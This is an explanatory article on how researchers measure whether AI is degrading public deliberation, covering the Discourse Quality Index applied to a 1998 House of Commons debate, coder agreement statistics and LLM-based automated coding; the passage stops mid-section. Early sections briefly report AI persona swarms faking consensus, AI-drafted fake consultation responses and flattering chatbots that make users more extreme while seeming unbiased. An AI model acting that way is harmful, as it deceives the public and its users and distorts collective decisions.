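# How to measure whether AI systems are degrading the quality of public deliberation

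## What public deliberation is and what proof of decline requires

Public deliberation is the exchange of reasons about what people should do collectively. It happens in parliaments, government consultations, newspapers and online forums. Political scientists have been scoring its quality since the early 2000s, mostly by applying a written codebook to speeches. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) have written some of the text in these places, and some scholars and officials fear that this is making debate worse.

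Suppose a town council proposes to close the street outside a primary school to cars. A parent supports the closure because drivers have twice hit children there at drop-off time. A baker objects that most of her morning customers come by car. If the parent then suggests closing the street only from eight to nine, which would protect the children and limit the bakery's loss of car customers to that hour, she has answered the baker's objection instead of repeating her own view. The council also has an option that nobody had in mind when the meeting began. A show of hands at the start would have recorded only how many people were on each side.

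Philosophers have treated that difference as important. Jürgen Habermas described argument as speech in which people try to defend or criticise a disputed claim, with no force at work except that of the better argument. Later theorists used this idea to explain legitimacy, which is what entitles a decision to acceptance even from those who opposed it. In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 2*, Thompson and Guttmann say that the first purpose of deliberation is to make collective decisions legitimate. They start from scarcity. There is not enough health care for everyone to have all they want, so citizens have to argue about who gets what. Legitimacy requires less than justice does. John Rawls held that an institution can be unjust and still legitimate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains. The baker may still think the closure is wrong but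 accept it, provided the council gave her reasons, treated her with respect and answered her objection.

Reasons are also useful after the vote. *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, a chapter by the same two theorists, describes the American debate before the Iraq war as poor deliberation. But because the administration had given reasons, including the threat of weapons of mass destruction, critics had specific claims to dispute once the fighting was over.

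Not every democratic theorist accepts this standard. Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe put conflict and difference nearer the centre of democratic life. Someone who agrees with them could see a bad-tempered debate as a sign of health and would not worry much about a falling score for respect.

### What people expect AI to do to debate

Those who fear that AI will harm deliberation worry mainly about fake participants. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time. They pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to replies and need little human supervision. An operator with thousands of them could fake a consensus. People revise their opinions partly by looking at what others seem to think, and readers will count a thousand personas as a thousand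 people, even though personas with one owner provide about as much information as one person. The paper also describes cheaply produced AI text crowding feeds until human conversation is hard to find and people retreat into private groups. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) worries about speed. If AI drafts a ballot initiative, organises the signatures and tailors the persuasion, a campaign that once took years could take days, leaving people little time to argue about it.

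So far, the evidence for these harms is limited. Schroeder and his co-authors say the harms depend on how platforms and governments behave. They also report that in the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue, however, that AI can overcome the slowness and expense of human-run operations. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African information systems, finds that the components of such swarms are emerging but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

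Good deliberation is already scarce. A citizens' assembly typically seats 50 to 200 people, while an open comment period admits everyone but produces little exchange because participants state their views and leave. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that LLMs could narrow the gap between the two by summarising thousands of contributions, translating between languages and helping people say what they mean. In one experiment they cite, an LLM asked people Socratic questions about their own positions without adding outside information. Extreme positions softened because people became better at taking other perspectives, but the quality of their arguments did not improve. Measuring only the quality of arguments would have missed this benefit.

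Kotran (2026) argues in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling a social media feed should get better information. Kotran's reasons are that feeds reward whatever holds attention, while chatbots answer the question asked, and that developers need chatbots to be accurate because lawyers and bankers pay for them. Kotran adds that Harvard's Ash Center, writing in late October 2026, knew of no standout case in which deepfakes had significantly misled a group of voters in the US midterms, although campaigns had spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements.

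This argument relies on commercial incentives, which also push the other way. Enríquez and his co-authors cite experiments in which flattering chatbots made users' attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet users judged the flattering bot to be the unbiased one. They also concede that the good results come from carefully designed settings and do not show that AI-assisted deliberation already works reliably elsewhere.

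The two camps are mostly describing different things. Fake personas could be degrading a public forum while chatbots give its members better information at home. The net effect is hard to guess without data.

### How AI enters a debate and what text it leaves

Instruments that score debate need text to work on, and AI can influence a debate without leaving any.

Drafting seems to be the most common route at present. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 surges in the volume or complexity of requests to government, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. In almost all of them, an LLM wrote the text and a person submitted it by hand. Many cases concern courts and benefits, but others involve comments on environmental assessments in Germany, local planning consultations in the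 UK and consultations on Japan's energy plan. Researchers can score such comments like any others where an authority publishes them, but they can't do this with unpublished letters to politicians. A senior caseworker for a Labour member of the British parliament estimates that half the emails her office receives, none of which are public, involve AI, according to Сизов (2026), in *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*, a Ukrainian version of a Guardian report.

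It is not always clear whose words an AI-drafted text contains. During a European Commission consultation on tobacco rules, Philip Morris put up posters with QR codes in tobacco shops. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports that two Dutch newsrooms found the company had used AI to generate hundreds of fake "citizen" responses. Torbidoni (2026) reports their allegation that AI wrote a third of all responses. The consultation had drawn over 40,000 contributions a week before it closed (Eunews, 2026), so a third would be more than 13,000. Perhaps "hundreds" covers only the responses that the reporters could trace to the company. Philip Morris says its tool helps people who want to take part, and a coder grading the text could not tell whether the people who scanned the code held the view the tool wrote out for them, as some may well have.

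Automated accounts can post plenty of text, which a researcher can study after identifying the accounts, but they can also take part without writing anything. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) records 118,756 responses in the autumn of 2023, of which officials judged 90,835 to be the work of bots. The data in these responses did not fit the path a person would follow through the form, and many were duplicates sent at high frequency from a few internet addresses. None of them used any of the form's 27 free-text boxes, and all but two answered just three multiple-choice questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news account of a study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore. A scheme for grading arguments would therefore have missed them. The study also does not establish that AI was involved;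 the Guardian described the bots that way, but a simple script could have submitted the responses.

Chatbots' private answers also leave no public trace. Kotran cites Pew surveys from 2026 in which half of American adults had used a chatbot, a quarter used one daily and 42% used one to search for information. The conversations are stored on company servers. If the parent in the school street asked a chatbot for accident figures, researchers could only look for the effect in what she later said at the hearing.

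Ranking and summarising change what readers see of other people's contributions. An algorithm that pushes the best-argued comments to the bottom of a page doesn't alter any comment, so the page's average score stays the same while the debate readers see gets worse. To catch this, a researcher would have to weight each comment by how many people saw it. Summaries are easier to check, because anyone with the original contributions can compare them with the summary. Enríquez and colleagues cite work showing that LLM summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the contributions.

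### Five things to show

Showing that AI is degrading public deliberation requires a valid measure of deliberative quality, a baseline from before AI text was common, an estimate of how much of the debate AI wrote, a comparison that rules out other causes, and an effect large enough to matter.

A measure must be reliable to be useful, but a reliable measure is not necessarily valid. Reliability is how far independent coders give the same text the same score. If two people grade a hundred speeches from the school-street hearing and agree on ninety, the scheme looks fairly reliable, though statisticians then make a deduction for the agreement that guessing would produce. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. If a rule gave one point for every "because", any two coders would agree perfectly, but "close the street because I say so" would earn a point even though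 it gives no real justification. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026), which uses LLMs to write codebooks for discourse quality, makes the same distinction, so it also checks its scores against other validated signs of good deliberation.

AI text particularly threatens the validity of these instruments. When only people wrote letters to the council, a well-reasoned letter was some evidence that a resident had thought about the street. Now a chatbot can supply the reasons, and the letter scores the same whether or not anyone has weighed them. Scores could therefore rise while deliberation declined. The best known of these instruments, the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), is a coding scheme developed in 2003, well before this problem arose.

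The baseline is the level and trend of quality before AI text became common. The level is easy to overestimate. Canadian Government Executive's *Bot armies in public consultations* (2018) warned officials about automated accounts, and about low-paid workers doing the same job by hand, four years before ChatGPT. Maani and Gilmore mention an earlier British consultation, on plain tobacco packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses (99.6%) came from organised campaigns. Compared with that, a consultation full of near-identical AI letters might not be a decline. The trend matters as much as the level, because if a forum's scores had been falling for ten years, they would probably have fallen again in 2023 even without chatbots.

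Proof of decline also requires the AI share, the proportion of texts that AI wrote wholly or in part. Without it, researchers can't tell whether quality fell where AI text appeared. Most estimates depend on AI-text detectors, classifiers that guess from the wording whether a model wrote something, so detector errors distort the estimates. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing will report an AI share of 5% in a debate with no AI text. Researchers also have to decide what to count, because a resident who asks a chatbot to fix her spelling and one who asks it for an opinion both end up with text that AI partly wrote.

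Even a good measure, a long baseline and an accurate share don't show what caused a change. A confounder is something other than AI that changed at the same time and could explain the same shift. If the council moved its hearings online in the month when residents took up chatbots, the video link might have made speeches ruder. Schmitz and colleagues plot yearly volumes for 12 services where someone had blamed AI for a surge, and only some of the surges begin around the release of ChatGPT. They make no causal claim, since policy changes and economic conditions also affect such volumes.

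The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that AI affected with the change in one that it did not. Take two invented town forums, graded from 0 to 3 on how well speakers justify their demands. Where chatbot text becomes common, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.5. In a similar forum that keeps chatbots out, it falls from 1.7 to 1.6. The estimated effect of AI is

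(1.5 − 1.8) − (1.6 − 1.7) = −0.2.

The fall of 0.1 in the chatbot-free forum is an estimate of the effect of everything other than chatbots. The result is only as reliable as the assumption that both forums would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used AI.

Spillover undermines that comparison. It occurs when AI text changes how people write even if they don't use AI themselves. Members of the chatbot-free forum pick up AI phrasing from other sites, or stop answering strangers carefully because any stranger might be a machine. If spillover caused half of their fall of 0.1, the true effect in the other forum was −0.25, and the calculation understated it. Unaffected forums become harder to find as AI text spreads.

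The last requirement is that the decline be large enough to matter. In a forum with a million comments, a drop of 0.01 on that scale could be statistically significant even if no participant noticed it. The threshold would be much higher for catastrophic erosion, a loss so deep or so hard to reverse that debate no longer serves its purpose in collective decisions. The volume of fake material is also not enough to establish a decline. In the vaping consultation, 79.6% of valid responses supported restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted the bots as people, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but officials caught the bots and the ban went ahead.

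## The Discourse Quality Index, worked on one House of Commons debate

The Discourse Quality Index is a set of scales, based on Habermas's account of good argument, that a trained reader can apply to a transcript. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) applies it to a House of Commons debate on the government's priorities for women, which took place on 27 February 1998 and lasted about five hours. Labour had been in office for less than ten months, and the Conservatives were in opposition for the first time since 1979.

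### From speech to score

The unit of analysis is the speech, which is whatever one person says at one point in the debate. An interruption counts as a separate speech. Coders score only the parts that make a demand, meaning a proposal about what people should or should not decide. They set aside clarifying questions and remarks on other subjects. At the school-street hearing, they would score "close the road from eight to nine" but not "how many customers come by car?" A resident who read out the accident figures and proposed nothing would also get no score, however useful the figures were.

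Coders then apply seven categories to each speech that makes a demand.

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech short; 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason without a link to the demand, or only an illustration; 2: one complete link between demand and reason; 3: at least two complete justifications |
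| Content of justification | 0: mentions the interests of a group or constituency; 1: neutral; 2a: appeals to the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b: appeals to the needs of the least advantaged |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: nothing explicitly positive or negative; 2: at least one explicitly positive statement |
| Respect for other people's demands | The same three codes |
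| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: acknowledges but disparages them; 2: acknowledges them neutrally; 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to another debate; 2: offers a compromise that fits this one |

A speech can get several codes for content, because an MP may speak up for both farmers and the whole country. Coders leave respect for counterarguments blank unless someone has raised a counterargument or the speaker anticipates one, and they leave respect for demands blank when the speaker obviously agrees with them. One explicitly positive statement is enough for the top code on any respect scale, even if the statements around it are negative. Speakers can leave the link between a demand and its reason unstated if the coder has no reasonable doubt that everyone in the debate understood it.

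The combined score (0 to 6) is the sum of the codes for justification (0 to 3) and respect for groups (0 to 2), plus one point for any appeal to the common good.

### Three speeches

Cheryl Gillan, a Conservative, asked whether a Labour MP shared her hope that the government would keep supporting fair play for women in Wales and elsewhere, and called for a firm commitment from the minister. She gave no reason for this demand, and the authors doubted that other MPs would have found the reason obvious, so they gave her 0 for justification. This is the only code they published for her alone, but their rules determine most of the others. She spoke about women's interests rather than society's, so she gets no point for the common good. Nobody in the debate disparaged a group, so she gets at least 1 for respect. A generous coder might give her 2, because she was pleased to hear an MP praise a Welsh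 women's organisation. Her total is therefore 1 or 2.

David Rendel, a Liberal Democrat, argued that men and women should be taxed separately because this helps abused women find the courage to leave home. The authors scored his justification as 2 because he explained how the policy would lead to the benefit. He gave no evidence that it does, but the scale does not require any. He gets 1 point for appealing to the common good, since abused women are plausibly among the least advantaged, and 1 for respect, since he neither praised nor criticised them. His total is 4.

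Harriet Harman, the Minister for Women, opened the debate. According to the official record, Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1998), she said that carers should have a second pension because their caring is a valuable contribution to society, and that the country needs better child care because it gives children a head start before school. Those are two complete justifications, so she scores 3 for justification. She also said that the economy depends on women's work and that elderly women living alone are some of the poorest people in Britain. Either remark would earn the one point for the common good. Her praise of carers earns 2 for respect, which brings her total to 6.

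Harman also got the top code, 3, for respecting a counterargument. Jacqui Lait, a Conservative, had asked what advice the minister had received from actuaries about women's longer lives, and how pensions would be funded equally. Harman replied that this was an important issue and that the pensions review was in touch with actuaries. Jane Griffiths, a Labour MP who had attacked the Conservatives' record, was coded differently. Robert Syms asked her whether women's position was not better than it had ever been, and she replied that she disagreed with him if he saw reason for complacency. The paper uses this reply as its example of ignoring a counterargument, because Griffiths had not dealt with Syms's claim. Harman had not answered Lait's questions either, but her reply was polite.

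Harman did better elsewhere in the same speech, when an MP asked why mothers who stay at home should get state help with child care. She answered that their children should not miss out on good pre-school education. The scale has no higher code for a reply like that. This makes the score easy to inflate, since anyone can tell a chatbot to begin every reply by calling the other person's point important.

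### How far the coders agreed

The two coders identified the same 56 speeches as making a demand. Each speech required nine judgments, including three on the content of the justification, for a total of 504. The coders agreed on 461 of these, or 91.5%.

Some of that agreement was very easy to reach. No speaker complained about an interruption and none offered a compromise, so all 56 speeches got the same code for participation and the same code for constructive politics. Every speech also mentioned the interests of some group. These three judgments per speech account for 168 of the 504. The coders agreed on 293 of the other 336, or 87.2%.

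To allow for guessing, the authors also reported Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two expert coders agreed on the level of justification for 73.2% of speeches. Kappa was 0.615, which implies that they would have agreed on about 30% if they had assigned the same mix of codes at random. By the usual rule of thumb this is "substantial" agreement, but the coders still differed on 15 of the 56 speeches, on the scale closest to what most people mean by a good argument.

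Agreement on respect toward counterarguments was higher, at 89.3%, but kappa was only 0.559 because counterarguments were rare. Both coders judged the category inapplicable in 46 speeches. At least one coder saw a counterargument in the other ten, but both saw one in only five, and they gave the same code in four of those. The 1998 debate therefore provides very little evidence that coders can reliably judge how speakers treat opposing arguments.

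Steiner and Steenbergen, two of the index's four designers, coded the debate. They first worked separately, and the agreement figures come from that stage. They then reviewed each disagreement until both were convinced of one code. Research assistants with only the written instructions might well agree less often. They would also need a great deal of time to code a large archive, which is why other researchers have tried to automate the work.

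### What the average can and cannot show

Across the 56 speeches, the three-part index had a mean of 3.98 and a standard deviation of 1.70. Its parts were strongly correlated, at 0.79 on average. Steenbergen and colleagues took this as evidence that they measure one underlying quality.

Respect for other people's demands correlated negatively with each of the other components, at between −0.43 and −0.83, though only nine speeches could be compared on all five. In those speeches, MPs who scored higher on the other components tended to show less respect for what the other side wanted. The paper suggests that Britain's competitive politics or the recent election might be responsible, and it leaves this component out of the index.

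Later evidence suggests that the problem is wider than one debate. In a chapter of *Research Methods in Deliberative Democracy* (Ercan, Asenbaum and colleagues, 2022), Bächtiger and two co-authors re-analyse 29 parliamentary debates from Switzerland, the United States and Germany. Sophisticated justification was correlated with appeals to the common good (0.61) but barely with respect for demands and counterarguments (0.08). Public debates tended to be stronger on justification, while closed debates tended to show more respect and compromise. A study that reports only a total score could therefore miss a real change. If chatbots made comments better argued but less respectful, the two effects might cancel out.

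The average also depends on who is speaking. Main speakers in the 1998 debate averaged 5.48 and everyone else 2.94, which works out to 23 speeches by main speakers and 33 by others. If the Speaker had allowed another 33 contributions of the same quality as those 33, the mean would have fallen from 3.98 to about 3.60 without anybody arguing worse. Length probably explains part of the gap between the two groups. A coder gives credit for complete justifications and kind words wherever they occur and takes nothing off for weak passages, so a long speech has more chances to score. This is a serious problem for studies of AI because a chatbot can lengthen a comment in seconds. Researchers would at least have to compare texts of similar length.

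Some scales could not have shown a decline from 1998. Constructive politics, for example, was already at 0 in every speech. Other forums may have the same problem, since Bächtiger, Steenbergen and colleagues (2010) cite studies suggesting that discussions rarely come close to the deliberative ideal, although groups sometimes do surprisingly well by its standards.

### Why the index leaves out sincerity

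Habermas also required authenticity, which means that speakers do not deceive others about their intentions, but the index has no category for it. Steenbergen and his co-authors argued that coders would have to guess a speaker's true preferences, which nobody can observe, to compare them with her stated ones, and that this would introduce large and possibly systematic errors. They advised coders to note any impression of insincerity alongside the scores, and thought the index fitted Habermas's theory very well even without measuring authenticity.

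That was a reasonable trade-off for the House of Commons in 1998. MPs often repeat a party line, and officials may draft a minister's speech, but she has to defend it in person and would struggle if she did not understand her own case. Hansard shows other members interrupting Harman's opening speech at least seven times, with questions about child benefit, tax relief and how many parents had found work under a government scheme.

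Someone who sends a written comment to a consultation faces no such test. Authenticity used to depend mainly on whether speakers believed what they said. With AI drafting, researchers also have to ask whether the person whose name is on the text did any of the reasoning in it. People who scanned Philip Morris's QR code may have sincerely opposed the tobacco rules without thinking of any of the arguments in their submissions.

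Other researchers have tried to put sincerity back. Bächtiger and his co-authors warn in their chapter that a speaker could score highly on every scale while using sophisticated "cheap talk". They recommend codes that Michael Neblo and colleagues developed. Coders of differing political views judge whether an argument is sound and whether the speaker is sincere. The coders agreed about 80% of the time, but this shows only that readers form similar impressions. A fluent machine-written letter could mislead them all in the same way. Anyone using these scores to study AI needs separate evidence of who wrote the text.

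### Whether anyone listened

A debate isn't good if nobody responds to anyone else's points, even if every speech is well justified. The 2003 index measures this reciprocity only through respect for counterarguments, a category that both coders applied to just five speeches.

Researchers have since added more direct measures, several of which Ercan and colleagues cover. Seraina Pedrini and colleagues record whether speakers refer to other participants and to their arguments. Staffan Himmelroos and Henrik Christensen look for speakers who weigh a counterargument when making their own case. An updated version of the index, following Jennifer Stromer-Galley's 2007 work on coding group discussions, counts how often members of each social group speak and how many words they use. A group can speak often and still be ignored, so Marlène Gerber also checks whether members of other groups respond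 to its arguments.

Choucair's *Mapping and Measuring Listening in Public Communication Settings* (2025) describes a 2012 version by Steiner in which coders decide whether a speaker ignores, distorts or deals correctly with what others have said. For online discussions, Esau and Friess count a reply as reciprocity only if it is on topic, respectful and reasoned.

Scudder (2022), in *Measuring Democratic Listening*, objects that measures based on responses treat silence as a failure to listen. Someone may say nothing because the speaker has persuaded her, or because other people are dominating the conversation. Scudder's alternative, the Listening Quality Index, gives each listener a separate score for each speaker, so a conversation in which four people all speak produces twelve scores. The listener moves up one level for each of these conditions:

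1. She reports having listened.
2. She does not silence the speaker by interrupting.
3. She can recall something the speaker said.
4. She responds in some way, if only with a nod.
5. She responds to the substance.
6. The speaker reports feeling heard.

The order of the conditions matters because a listener's score stops at the first one she fails. If she lets the speaker finish and then nods, but cannot recall anything the speaker said, she scores 2.

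This comes closer to measuring listening than anything in the 2003 index, but it requires an observer and a survey soon after the discussion, so nobody can apply it to an old transcript. Harman clearly replied to Lait, but it is too late to find out whether Lait felt heard. The Listening Quality Index therefore cannot supply a baseline from before ChatGPT, except for discussions where someone collected this data at the time.

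It could still be useful for debates in which people use AI. A participant who let a chatbot write her reply might not remember what she was replying to, and the recall question would reveal that. Scudder, however, counts a substantive reply as proof of recall. This made sense when people wrote their own replies, but a study of AI-assisted discussion would have to ask the recall question every time.

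Choucair accepts Scudder's point for face-to-face conversation but defends using responses to measure listening in public debate. An MP who stays silent may still be listening closely, but it is much harder to believe that newspapers, ministers and parliament are listening if they all fail to respond to a group's complaint for years. On that view, researchers can still learn something about listening from archives if they look for patterns over long periods and do not draw strong conclusions from a single missing reply.

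### Do the scores predict anything?

Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), in *Conclusion and research outlook*, acknowledge that passing reliability tests does not make their index valid. One test of validity is whether a score predicts something outside the text, such as changes in participants' attitudes or other people's judgments of the conversation's quality. Psychologists call this criterion validity.

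Gillespie and Goddard (2023), in *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue*, looked for such evidence in 67 studies of online discussion. The studies used 123 different indicators, including incivility, disagreement and the presence of a justification. The indicators measured recognisable parts of deliberation fairly well, at least for civility and rationality, which accounted for 74 of the 123. Only three measured equality. Reliability was middling to low. For 54 indicators that only human coders had applied, the studies reported either no agreement statistic or one below 0.50.

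The rating for criterion validity was low. Researchers had more often treated an indicator as the outcome to explain than tested whether it predicted anything else. They had assumed, for example, that a less civil thread was a worse one, although people also use incivility to fight oppression or to show familiarity with friends. A low rating can therefore mean that nobody had tested for a link, which is weaker evidence against the indicator than a test that found none. One study that did test for a link asked people to rate Twitter conversations and found modest associations between features of the text and the ratings.

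The review did not cover parliaments, so it is only indirect evidence about the 1998 scores. But the weakness it identifies affects any claim that AI is damaging debate. If justification scores on a forum fell by 0.3 after chatbots arrived, researchers could say that people were giving fewer complete reasons, but not yet that members understood one another less or made worse decisions. The index also has no threshold below which a debate counts as bad.

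### Stories, jokes and anger

Some political theorists reject the standard itself. Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young argued that a focus on rational argument shuts out people who make their case through testimony, storytelling or rhetoric, many of whom belong to groups that already have little influence. Under the 2003 codes, a demand backed only by an illustration scores no more than 1 for justification, which gives this complaint some support.

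The index has no code for humour, which the theorist Sammy Basu considers a virtue because it can make a debate more open. Sarcasm can lower a speaker's score. When Margaret Hodge complained that the Conservatives had put a man in charge of women's issues, Bernard Jenkin asked whether abolishing woman-free zones now meant creating "man-free zones". The coders treated this as disrespect for her demand, but he was also making an argument about consistency, which the respect scale doesn't measure.

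Emotion is largely missing as well, because coders work from the printed words. When Harman joked that men were still a rare sight in the kitchen, Hansard records only an interruption, so a reader cannot tell whether MPs laughed or jeered.

Coders using the index can still give credit to remarks that draw on personal experience. Jackie Ballard, a Liberal Democrat, said she had been a single parent on income support and knew that people in that position have no savings to fall back on. She was asking for benefits to help people return to work, and the coders counted her remark as an appeal to the common good because it concerned the least advantaged. Some later versions of the index record personal stories separately. They have been applied to Europolis, a discussion among citizens from across the European Union, where, according to Ercan and colleagues, participants who gave sophisticated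 justifications also told stories. The two therefore do not seem to be rival styles. That does not fully answer Sanders and Young, because people who only tell stories would still score low on justification.

Another objection is that outsiders cannot know what a speech meant to the people who heard it. A speaker in a parliamentary debate may give a long justification for voters at home, without trying to persuade the other side. Bächtiger himself now favours choosing indicators to suit the forum, with more weight on argument in parliaments and on respectful exchange in citizens' groups. If he is right, comparing a parliament's score with Reddit's is a poor way to judge which has the better debate, and it is safer to compare one forum with itself over time.

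A constant bias against stories would do little harm in such a comparison, since it would lower the scores from before and after ChatGPT alike. But the bias would stop being constant if people began using chatbots to turn their experiences into formal arguments. Without a chatbot, the baker might have told the council about the mornings when hardly anyone came in because roadworks had closed the street. With a chatbot's help, she might instead send an argument about local commerce and consumer access. Her justification score might rise from 1 to 3, but the council would no longer learn what happened in her shop.

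## Using language models to code debate quality at scale

Fifty-six speeches were enough to try out the Discourse Quality Index, but a study of whether debate has got worse since 2022 needs far more. Suppose the average combined score in a parliament falls by 0.1, as it would if one speaker in ten lost a point. The standard deviation of that score in the 1998 debate was 1.70. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need

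n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.7² / 0.1² ≈ 4,500

speeches from each period.

That assumes the speeches are independent, but speeches from one debate resemble each other because they share a topic and a chair. If each debate has 50 speeches whose scores correlate at 0.1, researchers have to multiply the figure by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9. They then need about 26,700 speeches, or about 535 debates, per period. Longer debates would hardly help, because at that correlation 50 speeches from one debate carry as much information as 8.5 independent ones, and 500 would carry less than 10.

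Bosley (2024), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, puts the cost of an expert coder at about $10 per speech. At that rate, paying experts to code both periods once would cost more than $530,000, which few projects could afford.

### From word counts to AQuA

The first attempts at automation relied on simple features of the text. In 2015, Wyss and colleagues used a dictionary of word categories to estimate the complexity of thinking in Swiss parliamentary debates. DelibAnalysis, which Fournier-Tombs and Di Marzo Serugendo published online in 2019, used machine learning to predict the DQI scores of online comments.

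*AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) combines 20 classifiers into one score. Each classifier rates a comment from 0 to 3 on one feature, such as whether it justifies a claim, proposes a solution or insults someone. Each classifier is a general language model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the team trained for that feature. The team built and tested the adapters on 13,069 German comments, mostly from news outlets' Facebook pages, that trained coders had already labelled.

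To decide how much each feature should count, the team turned to 1,742 comments that crowd workers had also read. Nine workers voted on whether each comment enriched the discussion. A feature's weight is the correlation between the trained coders' ratings and the crowd's verdicts. AQuA multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and rescales the total to run from 0 to 5:

AQuA = 5 × (weighted sum + 1.67) / 6.66.

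Suppose the parent in the school-street dispute writes that the council should close the road from eight to nine because drivers have hit children at drop-off time. If her comment gets the top rating of 3 for relevance (weight 0.209), stating a fact (0.183), justification (0.290) and proposing a solution (0.395), and 0 for everything else, its weighted sum is 3.23 and its AQuA score is 3.68. If she also addresses the baker and responds to the baker's objection, with top ratings for both, the score drops to 3.53 because references to other users and to their arguments have slightly negative weights.

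Some of the weights are based on very little data. Remarks about another user's personal characteristics have one of the largest positive weights, 0.211, but only one of the 178 comments rated for that feature contained such a remark. Discrimination also has a small positive weight, based on eight comments.

The classifiers' accuracy also varies by feature. Behrendt and her co-authors report F1 scores, which combine the share of a feature's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct (1 is perfect). The average was 0.78, but the score was 0.69 for justification, 0.48 for sarcasm and 0.37 for relevance. They also checked whether AQuA just measures length and found that medium-length contributions scored highest. The shortest scored lowest, however, so padding a very short comment could still raise its score. Fluent text also does well. In *The Deliberative Deficit*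 (2026), groups made up entirely of AI agents score about as high as European citizens.

In *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?*, Kroon, Trilling and colleagues (2025) tried more than 50 automated measures on 3,862 hand-coded comments about news videos and found strong variation between types of tool. Two teams using different tools could therefore find different trends in the same comments.

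### How an LLM coder works

An LLM coder can score comments using only written instructions, without the many labelled comments an adapter needs. Researchers can revise the LLM's codebook by editing a document. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's move toward LLM coders.

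Bosley's preprint shows how researchers set up a language model to code speeches. In the prompt, they first tell the model to act as an expert political scientist and explain the theory behind the DQI. They then give it the codebook, the answer format, and some speeches that people have already scored. After these, they add the beginnings of up to four preceding speeches, followed by the speech to code. The model writes a short rationale and a score for each category. For the parent's proposal, it might write that she links the closure to the accidents, and give her 2 for level of justification. Finally, the researchers compare the model's scores with those of human coders on speeches not used as examples.

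Bosley did this with about 1,000 hand-coded speeches from the US Congress, setting aside a fifth of them for the comparison. Without examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o was off by 0.67 points on average across the categories, while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek Coder 2 were off by almost 1. With 25 examples, DeepSeek's error fell to 0.43. The other two needed about 50 examples to reach a similar error. Bosley (2025), the published version of the paper, tests models from OpenAI and Google and also finds that improvement levels off at 25 to 50 examples. It reports agreement comparable to that of human coders on standard reliability statistics.

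The preprint used a much weaker standard, treating an average error of 1 as roughly the level of a good human coder. On a scale with only the codes 0 and 1, a coder with an average error of 1 is wrong every time. Averaging across categories also makes the models look more accurate, because it includes participation, which is nearly always coded as normal. On respect for counterarguments, DeepSeek's error was still around 0.9 with about 20 examples, and on level of justification its error grew as Bosley added more examples.

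The prompt also left out much of the debate, because it included only the first 3,000 characters of the speech being coded and the first 500 characters (around 80 words) of each preceding one. If the baker had objected at the end of a long speech, the coder could not have determined whether the parent answered her. Later models accept much longer prompts, so researchers can now include the whole debate.

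Cost is no longer the obstacle. Bosley puts the price of coding a speech with DeepSeek at about 1.25 cents. At that price, coding the two periods in the sample-size example would cost around $670.

### Agreement with people, and between models

An LLM coder can match human coders and still measure debate quality poorly if the human coders disagree with each other. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, illustrates this. Two people and an ensemble of four models scored 200 House of Commons speech acts about public safety on three categories. Liu wrote the codebook and was the lead coder.

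| Category | Two people, AC1 | Ensemble and lead coder, AC1 | Two people, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

AC1 and kappa both correct for chance agreement, but kappa drops sharply when most speeches get the same code, so Liu switched to AC1 after planning to rely on kappa. The switch is defensible for respect for groups, where about 90% of the speech acts got the middle code. The result for counterarguments is still unreliable, because the two human coders had different ideas of what counts as answering an opponent. The lead coder gave 47.5% of the speech acts the top code, and the second coder gave it to 1%. The ensemble's 0.48 means only that it agreed with the lead coder as poorly as the second coder did. If the lead coder had coded the years before ChatGPT and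 the second coder the years after, answers to counterarguments would have seemed to nearly disappear from the House of Commons.

Liu blames the wording of the codebook, which a better model would not fix. *From DQI to C-DQI* tests whether an LLM can write a better codebook. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini ten transcripts of committee meetings in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and told it to define measures of discourse quality. They made other codebooks from academic papers alone, or from both papers and transcripts. Six models then applied each codebook, and the original DQI, to 100 more transcripts.

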